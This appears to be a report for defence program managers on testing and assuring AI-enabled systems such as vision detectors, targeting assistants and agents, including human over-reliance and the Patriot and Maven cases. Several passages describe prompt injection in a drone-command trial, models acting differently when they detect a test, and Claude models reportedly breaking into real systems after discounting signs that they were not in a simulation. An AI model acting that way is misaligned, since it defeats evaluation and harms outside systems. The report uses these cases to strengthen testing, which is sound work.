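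These flights are good evidence that a team can test unproven agents without undue danger. They are weaker evidence that the agents are reliable, because the count of 27 intercepts does not show how often a safety trip or a pilot had to intervene. The final fallback was also a trained pilot in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over, so its automatic fallback would have to return it to safe flight on its own. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a monitor that supervised a neural-network pilot in a simulation of the X-62A, and concluded that developing suitable fallbacks still needs significant research.

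### A civil example on the ground

Taxiing is an easier case for civil engineers because a stopped aircraft is usually safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The team followed the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard, used several different monitors, and applied formal methods to generate some of the critical software from a mathematical specification. The system stayed safe even when the network was defective, but it was a demonstration and has no service record comparable to that of Auto GCAS.

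### Limits on domain and authority

A program can also avoid some errors by not using the component where it performs badly. The detector in the earlier example finds 98 percent of vehicles in clear air but only 68 percent in dust. If one flight in ten is dusty, switching the detector off in dust cuts its average miss rate from 5 percent to 2 percent. But the crew then loses its help when the site is hardest to see. It may be better to leave the detector on in dust and have the screen show any vehicles it finds, but never indicate that a site is clear.

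Such limits work only if something can reliably detect when the system has left its operating domain. A clock, an altimeter and a satellite receiver can enforce limits on time, height and place. No simple instrument can detect an unfamiliar kind of truck, and getting a model to detect unfamiliar inputs is still a research problem.

Hobbs and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical test that shows how much a cautious team might exclude. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft, but only by day, in clear weather, within a fixed band of altitudes and with no other traffic nearby. If another aircraft came close, a safety pilot would take over. These limits are sensible for a first test, but a wingman that needed them in service would be of little use in a war. The National Academies note that carmakers turn off automated driving features in higher-risk situations,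 which is a milder version of the same trade-off.

An enemy can exploit these limits. If smoke switches the detector off, enemy troops can disable it by lighting a fire. Program managers should therefore ask how easily someone could push the system out of its domain, and what the crew would do then.

Designers can also restrict the commands that a component may give. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software that lets a general-purpose language model command drones through a server with fixed limits. During one real flight, the server refused a command with a target 30 meters outside the permitted area, and the aircraft held its position and later landed normally. The command came from a script, so the test shows that the boundary worked but does not measure how often a model would try to cross it. In a separate trial, someone planted a malicious instruction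 in the model's input, but the model refused to follow it, so the trial did not test the outer safeguards.

A geographic boundary limits where a drone can fly regardless of why the model chose a bad target, but it doesn't prevent errors inside the boundary. A drone can stay in its permitted area for the whole flight and still photograph or strike the wrong truck.

### Why images and targeting advice are harder

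All the successful monitors above check quantities that ordinary instruments can measure, such as height, speed and distance. Engineers can write down which values are dangerous, and they have a maneuver that usually restores safety. A monitor for the vehicle detector would have to check whether the boxes on the screen are correct. If a simple, verified program could do that, the program manager would use it instead of the network.

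AVSI gives the example of an image classifier that must be right 93 percent of the time. That requirement applies across many images, so a monitor cannot use it to tell whether the classifier is wrong about a particular one. AVSI also doubts that a vote among "independent" models would solve the problem, because nobody knows how to make the models independent enough. It suggests monitoring the consequences instead. If the classifier guides an aircraft around obstacles, the monitor only has to check that the aircraft stays a safe distance from each obstacle, whatever the obstacle is.

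For the helicopter, a lidar that measures the height of the ground could warn the crew about anything tall enough to damage the aircraft, whether a truck, a boulder or a haystack. The network would still be useful for picking out likely sites from farther away, and its misses would matter less.

Safety in targeting depends on identifying the object correctly. The X-62A's safety trips can keep an agent from hitting the ground, but they cannot detect whether it has intercepted the wrong aircraft. A targeting system can fall back on not firing, but it has no reliable trigger for doing so, and holding fire can also lead to deaths if troops are under attack. Software can reject coordinates inside a hospital's grounds or outside the area of operations, and it can require a recent image from a second sensor. Those checks are easy to add and worth having, but a farmer's truck on an ordinary road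 would pass all of them.

Advice from a general-purpose model is even harder to check, because the model may combine dozens of reports into a judgment about what an enemy unit intends. Software can confirm that the cited reports exist and that the distances are consistent, but an officer has to decide whether the judgment is sound, and may have only a few minutes to do so.

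## Testing: how much evidence is enough

No simple monitor can check whether the vehicle detector's boxes are right, so the case for fielding it depends heavily on testing beforehand. A test shows how often the detector failed on one set of landings. That failure rate is a good forecast of failures in service only if there are enough test landings and they resemble the ones crews will make.

### Choosing the test cases

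The operating domain lists the conditions in which the detector must work, but not how often each occurs. Testers need these frequencies because a failure rate is an average over the landings that crews make. Software engineers call the frequencies the operational profile, and a squadron can supply a rough one from its flight records. Testers then draw cases at random within each condition. They may take extra cases in dust to measure performance there more precisely, as long as they then weight each condition's result by its frequency. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of vehicles in clear air and 20 percent in dust. A test with equal numbers of vehicles in each condition would show 11 percent missed, but a squadron that meets dust on one landing in ten should expect 3.8 percent.

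Testers who are looking for faults instead pick the landings most likely to go wrong, such as those with low sun or a truck half under a tree. Makers of self-driving cars also prefer testing selected dangerous scenarios to driving millions of ordinary miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that finding more faults this way does not always make a car much safer. If the scenarios expose only faults that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, fixing them achieves less than fixing one that ordinary driving would reveal every five years. In their models, neither method is always better. A program therefore needs both selected and ordinary test cases, and should calculate the failure rate only from cases whose frequency in service is known.

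The program office has to keep the test images from the contractor and also separate them from the training images by flight and place. A camera may take 500 pictures of one truck during a single approach. If half of them go into the training set and half into the test set, the detector will score well because it was trained on pictures of the same truck. Holding back whole flights for testing, and preferably whole regions, prevents this.

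A test set also loses value each time developers revise the system after seeing the results. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a simulation study of a learned drone pilot in forests, the team revised its safety software after flying 36 of the 180 test missions, so it also calculated the results for the other 144 alone. Success rates hardly changed, at 52 and 54 percent for two versions of the pilot. But all 180 missions took place in the same simulated forests, so the team made no claim about new forests.

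### What each stage can show

| Stage | What testers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Run a frozen version on held-back images, then on instrumented flights | Faults that are still cheap to fix, and performance against the specification | How ordinary crews will use it |
| Simulation | Run thousands of artificial landings | Behavior in situations too rare or dangerous to fly | Effects that the simulator leaves out or models badly |
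| Operational test | Have ordinary crews fly realistic missions | Whether crews choose safer landing sites with the detector than without it | Failures too rare to occur in a few dozen flights |
| Red-team test | Have specialists try to defeat the system | That a weakness exists, and how much effort it takes to exploit | That no other weakness remains |

Developmental tests let engineers separate causes that would be hard to tell apart in a full mission. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that when the aircraft missed its target in the first real flights, the cause could have been the learned controller or the vision system. The researchers then flew the controller against virtual targets, six times with a stationary one and eight times with a moving one, and found that it flew much as it had in simulation. However, after passing through a stationary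 target, the controller sometimes maneuvered violently to bring it back into view.

However, a system can be unsafe even when each component works well. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, concludes that analyzing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft functions. An accurate detector could still be dangerous if its warnings reached the pilot two seconds late.

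Operational tests need a baseline for comparison. Testers can have crews assess the same sites with and without the detector, in random order, and can include dirty lenses and tired pilots. The tests also need an uncooperative opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A's dogfights had left out real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The 2026 intercepts filled the sensor gap by using a live infrared sensor.

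### Checking the simulator

Testers need to check a simulator before anyone relies on its results. They fly a set of real approaches and recreate them in the simulator. They should then compare the individual misses as well as the averages. If the detector misses three trucks in 100 both times, but not the same three, the simulator has reproduced the failure rate but not the causes of the misses.

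A simulator can also be accurate for one quantity and poor for another, so testers who check only one may trust it too much. *ASTER* (2026) compared simulated and real flights of a small drone carrying a hanging load. Top speeds agreed to within 6 percent, but a single loop took 37 percent longer in reality (1.34 seconds) than in simulation (0.98 seconds).

Testers should therefore decide in advance which quantities matter and how large a difference they will accept. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025) describes a learned controller for Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot. The developers tested the controller in simulation, then on the ground, then aboard the International Space Station. When the robot undocked, it stopped short of its half-meter target but stayed within the acceptable margin.

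Engineers often adjust a simulator to match flight data. Lockheed Martin did this with missile-evasion software on the X-62A and says it could then test updates within hours (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026). This makes the simulator more useful, but the flights used to adjust it can't also prove that it is accurate. Testers need to keep some flights back for that, just as they keep back images. Even then, the evidence covers only conditions similar to those in the flights they kept back. *PASS* (2026), which simulates landings at different airports and in different weather, states that its data do not replace validation on real flights.

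### Attacks by a red team

A red team plays the enemy. For the vehicle detector, it might try paint, netting, smoke, plywood trucks or printed patterns that confuse the network. The program office should test the detector against red teams with different levels of access to it, because an enemy who has only watched the helicopters from the ground knows much less than one who has recovered a detector from a wreck.

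One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because a red team does not choose its attacks at random and may not have thought of the right one. Fifty failed attempts therefore cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. It is more useful to report how much effort an attack took, for example that two specialists with a captured detector needed three days and $40 of paint. After the contractor fixes the weakness, the office should bring in new attackers, since the first team has already tried its best ideas.

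### How many trials

Suppose the office wants 95 percent confidence that the detector finds at least 95 percent of vehicles. This means that a detector below that standard should have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. If the detector finds exactly 95 percent and the trials are independent, its chance of finding every vehicle in n trials is 0.95ⁿ. The office needs the smallest n for which this is 0.05 or less:

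n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 trials

The same calculation gives the number of trials, all without a failure, for higher standards.

| Reliability to show with 95 percent confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |
| 99.99 percent | 29,956 |

The last row matches the earlier target for landing sites, one missed vehicle in 10,000. The program would need almost 30,000 independent approaches to sites with a vehicle on them, without a single miss. Testers can plan to allow some failures if they run more trials. For the 95 percent standard, they need 93 trials if they allow one failure and 124 if they allow two.

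Good detectors can easily fail these tests. A detector that finds 99 percent of vehicles has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. To pass reliably, a contractor has to build a detector that performs much better than required, or negotiate a longer test that allows some misses.

Repeated attempts weaken the test. A detector with a detection rate of exactly 95 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing once, but about a 39 percent chance of passing at least one of ten tests, even if each test uses new images. Testers should report every attempt, including the failures.

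### When 1,000 images count as 33

All these figures assume independent trials, but the detector's errors on frames from one flight tend to occur together, as in Pai's taxiing example. Statisticians measure this with a within-group correlation, ρ, which is 0 if frames from the same flight are no more alike than frames from different flights and 1 if they all give the same result. If each flight supplies m frames, then

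equivalent independent frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 1,000 frames from ten flights, m is 100. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 30.7, or about 33 independent frames.

| Flights | Frames per flight | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

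Taking ten times as many frames on the same ten flights adds almost no evidence, whereas spreading the original 1,000 frames over 100 flights provides about eight times as much. The formula strictly describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when failures are rare. But it suggests that 1,000 perfect frames from ten flights would support a reliability of only about 91 percent, which is lower than 59 perfect independent trials would support. If a contractor advertises a million test images, the program manager should ask how many flights they came from.

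Published flight tests of learned systems are usually much smaller than these calculations require. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a joint project of the FAA and Daedalean. A neural network found the runway in camera images, and other software turned its output into landing guidance. In March 2021 the team tested the system on a small Cessna in Florida, with FAA researchers present. The team flew 18 approaches in two flights, some of them standard landings and some designed to test robustness.

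The team reported that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Even 18 perfect, independent approaches would have supported a claim of only 85 percent reliability, and approaches from two flights are not independent. The flights were useful mainly for showing that the system worked outside the laboratory and how it failed. For the safety assessment, the team also examined how well its data covered the operating domain, how large the network's errors were and how long they persisted across successive images.

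Contests between people and machines have the same problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a 2021 paper, describes an agent that beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulated dogfights. If the fights were independent, the score supports a win rate of at least 55 percent against that pilot in that simulator.

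### The limit at very low failure rates

For a system that runs continuously, the calculation uses hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−r × t). Setting this to 0.05 gives

t ≈ 3 ÷ r

To support a claim that a system fails no more than once per 100,000 hours, testers need 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could fly in a few years. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, they need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft about 340 years of continuous flight. Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show with 95 percent confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers.

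Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. The 1.14 million figure differs from 340,000 years because Butler and Finelli calculated an average wait and used a target ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours.

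Butler and Finelli at NASA also asked whether engineers could save time by finding faults, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. They applied this method to data from six experimental programs. The trend for one suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Accelerated testing helped only slow systems that testers could run much faster than real time.

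Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from what an observer should believe after a perfect test. If the observer has no other evidence, then after t₀ hours without a failure

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will survive the next 1,000 is only 50 percent. Good development practice isn't enough evidence either. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous products, an observer who knows nothing else should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. That is encouraging, but far below the confidence needed for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

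The one-in-a-billion target is reasonable even though testing alone cannot confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini defend it because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one. Similarly, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level while acknowledging that testers can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

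### Ways around the limit

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a partial earlier belief and assumes the worst case that fits that belief. Suppose design evidence justifies 90 percent confidence that the detector misses no more than one vehicle in 100,000. The worst case then gives a 90 percent chance that the miss rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is just above the allowed one in 10,000. Each successful detection makes the higher rate less likely, and after about 8,300 detections without a miss, the office can be 95 percent confident that the detector meets its target. Without the earlier evidence, it would need almost 30,000.

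The saving depends on strong prior evidence. If the office starts with 50 percent confidence, the same worst-case calculation requires about 33,000 successes, so the evidence does not reduce the testing needed. For the one-in-a-billion target, testing would still take about 95,000 years even with 90 percent confidence in a rate ten times better. Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

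Simulation can supply many more hours of testing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the rule for judging each answer are correct. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator hides a serious fault, a billion more simulated hours will not reduce that chance.

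Testers can also count a proxy, a milder event that occurs more often than the accident. For the detector, they could count vehicles found with less than a second to spare. A hundred late warnings give a much better estimate than zero crashes, and they show early whether a new version is worse. However, fewer proxy events may not mean fewer accidents. A new version might give fewer late warnings because it finds most trucks sooner, yet miss one unusual type altogether.

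Staged exposure lets commanders gather evidence in service while keeping the possible losses small. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty only by deploying at scale, but cannot justify doing so while so much uncertainty remains. The paper proposes combining validation and engineering rigor with feedback from deployment and a strong safety culture. A squadron might begin with clear days and familiar sites, then add night flights if nothing goes wrong. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 hours without a failure would support 95 percent confidence in only about the next 53 hours, so the early stages should be short unless other evidence is strong.

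This approach also depends on good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. A log for the detector should separate missed vehicles from false alarms. It also needs recordings, because if a crew climbs away after a warning and lands elsewhere, their safe landing does not show that the warning was right.

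None of these methods confirms a failure rate of one in a billion for a learned component. Together they can support targets such as one in 10,000 per landing, which is why it is so important that the designer shift the strictest requirements to simpler parts.

### General-purpose models

The calculations above require a defined trial and a right answer, but the tasks given to a targeting assistant built on a general-purpose model often have neither. An officer may ask it to summarize 40 reports or to judge which of 200 targets matters most, and two experienced officers may disagree about the best reply. Testers can make such tasks measurable by collecting real requests from exercises, then deciding in advance which facts an acceptable answer must include and which errors disqualify it. At least two officers can then grade the answers without knowing which model or person wrote each one.

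Testers should report results separately for each task, because performance on one is a poor guide to another. On the 2025 benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, the share of invented answers was as low as 27 percent for short factual questions but as high as 94 percent for questions about things that do not exist. Current models may do better, but testers should still include such questions, because an intelligence officer will sometimes ask about a unit that does not exist.

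The wording of a request can also change the answer. A tester can write each question ten ways, as a tired officer, a lawyer or a foreign ally might put it, and count how often the conclusion changes. Answers to versions of the same question are correlated, so 100 questions asked ten ways provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. If that correlation is 0.6, the 1,000 answers provide about as much evidence as 156 independent trials.

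Public test questions lose their value once they appear in training data. A model that can answer 60 percent of new questions correctly will score 72 percent if it has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the test. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology unveiled a platform that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A military buyer also needs its own secret questions, but they stop being secret once testers put them to a model that runs on the vendor's computers.

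Agents are harder to test because they take many steps and each step affects the next. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never recovers from an error, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61 percent of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so testers have to measure how often they complete whole tasks.

In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current test methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can specify a system's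 inputs, that its behavior is repeatable and that evidence stays current. Agents weaken all eight assumptions; for example, an agent that remembers past work differs from the one testers examined a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it.

Richard and colleagues conclude that these practices do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. With mature methods, testers may still support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission, that software enforces certain limits, or that the agent's results vary by a known amount from run to run. They reviewed methods and did not test any military agent, so their study cannot show how often such agents fail. It still gives a buyer good reason to reject a contractor's general statement that an agent is "reliable" and to ask which of the narrower claims the tests support.

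The gaps extend beyond agents. In 2023, the National Academies published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, a study of AI testing for the Air Force. In a 2025 report on safety-critical systems that draws on that study, they still found major gaps in the science and practice of testing. Much research measured only a model's accuracy on its task and left out qualities such as robustness and security. They also judged that existing methods of formal verification, which prove properties mathematically, could not scale to large language models.

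A capable model may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. If a targeting assistant is careful in exercises with invented place names and careless with real ones, 299 perfect exercises provide no evidence about its behavior in war. More exercises of the same kind would not help, because they would differ from the real task in the same way.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Richard and colleagues cite failures in evaluation programs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

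Testers can check whether a model behaves differently in exercises than in real use by preparing pairs of requests that are identical except for signs of an exercise, such as a training label or an invented country. They can also slip test requests into ordinary staff work, as long as a separate officer keeps the answers from anyone who might act on them. If the model behaves the same way in both settings, the exercise results are more credible, though the model may still have detected a sign the testers overlooked.

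## Preparing operators and commanders

Testing will not find all of the vehicle detector's errors, so many programs rely on a person to catch the rest. That person will also miss some, and how often depends on their training, the screen in front of them and the pace of the work.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an officer sees that a detector has labeled an object in an image "armored vehicle" and has to approve or refuse a strike. The officer may have information that the model lacks, for example that a convoy of refugees used the road that morning, but needs time to use it. If dust hides the vehicle's shape and the officer has only the image that the detector used, ten more minutes with that image will not help, but a second sensor or a recent report from the ground might.

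The officer also needs the authority to refuse a strike. American policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but an officer whose commander measures performance by strikes per hour may find it hard to refuse.

Finally, the officer has to know where the system fails. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, quoted in Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. An officer who knew only the average would have thought the system at least twice as accurate in bad weather as it was. Current models may do much better.

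### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance, which researchers call automation bias, means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. A user may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system gave no warning, like a pilot who stops looking at the landing site because the screen shows no boxes. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that deserves trust. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, by the account of Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

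Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this with military participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

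In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

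The researchers also found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concluded that under-reliance was the much more common error. The counts do not support this conclusion well. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers recorded 229 rejections. But cadets had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, so at that rate their initial answers would have conflicted with correct advice in only about 60 rounds. In most of the recorded rejections, the cadets were therefore probably already right and kept their answer.

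The result on over-reliance is stronger, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they were better at the task. The public identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, although the adjusted comparison accounts for this difference in skill. The cadets were also answering a survey, without lives at stake or a commander waiting for their answer.

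Evidence from other fields suggests that pressure makes over-reliance worse. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure raised the average weight people gave to AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54. People with more clinical experience gave it less weight. Higher stakes may not make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but deferred more often to wrong advice, though this increase was a trend and not a firm result.

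A more accurate system can also make its users less alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a new version of the detector makes half as many errors but crews catch a much smaller share of them, as many errors could go uncaught as before.

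### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defense system used no machine learning, but it shows how such errors combine in war. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The three crew members of the two aircraft died.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first incident. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight path and other features. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended toward its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about, so it did not answer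 Patriot's coded query. The battery could have tried a second type of code, but nobody had loaded it.

A person still decided to fire, but the battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so the crew had little information about nearby aircraft beyond their own radar. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

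In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how commanders tried to add a human check after the Tornado's loss. Units kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge of several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor found no missile, searched for a target with its own seeker and hit the F/A-18. The check failed because the officer did not know, or did not remember under pressure, what the order would do in that mode.

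Patriot's software made few errors for the number of aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 friendly flights and only nine enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, yet 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. As with the detector searching for armored vehicles, a large share of the alarms were wrong despite a low error rate per object, because real targets were rare. Crews who had learned to trust the system without question were badly prepared for this.

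The Army knew from earlier tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that crews' training did not cover this. An Army inquiry criticized that training for "rote drills". After the second shootdown, Air Force commanders overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without their permission, even in self-defense, although a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defense is unknown.

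### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Maven collects data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and a language model helps analysts search the data and compare plans. An operator can choose a target, select an aircraft or missile and order the strike in the same program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

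Kane and Chaudhry, who argue that the Pentagon's capacity for evaluation has not kept pace, report that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Dividing a day by 1,000 gives one target every 86 seconds. If ten teams worked around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target:

time per target = 24 hours × number of teams ÷ number of targets

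The pace later slowed. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.

| Targets per day | One target every | Time per target, 10 teams | Time per target, 40 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 58 minutes |
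| 500 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 342 (38-day average) | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The numbers of teams are illustrative, because public reports do not say how many people reviewed targets. Planners may also have checked many targets weeks or months earlier. If they had already checked two-thirds of the first day's list, ten teams would have had 43 minutes for each remaining target. It is also unclear how many targets came from the language model. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude suggested "hundreds", and ranking targets that analysts have already approved is less risky than proposing new ones.

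The arithmetic shows that a careful review of targets on the first day needed either a large staff or a lot of earlier work, but it does not show that anyone approved a target carelessly. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

### What inquiries have found about errors

Earlier checks also go out of date. On the first day of the campaign, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

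The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. People briefed on the investigation said officers at Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams (2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). The report was still unpublished on October 23. AI's role remained unresolved, and no published official finding attributes the strike to AI.

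Unofficial accounts conflict. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on unnamed sources who blamed people. According to Erfan (2026), Bloomberg later cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the article itself. Both accounts could be partly right, since a system working from old data can recommend a bad target and people using the same data can approve it.

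CNN's sources said that Pentagon software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but planners missed the analyst's note because their systems were not connected. If these reports are accurate, the planners needed that note and a rule against bypassing the warnings more than they needed extra minutes to review the old data.

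### Training and interfaces

A simple measure is to tell users how thoroughly a system has been tested. In the West Point experiment, the cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the public. The advice was equally likely to be right in both cases, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to its accuracy. A program office should therefore base such labels on its own test results and give them for each condition, so that a crew sees how much worse the detector performs in dust.

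Designers can also change what the screen shows and when. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision aids for medical emergencies, notes that people may respond differently to advice if they see it before making their own decision. It also describes systems that organize the evidence without recommending anything. In one experiment it cites, people making nutrition decisions learned more when AI gave them explanations without recommendations than when they had no AI support. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

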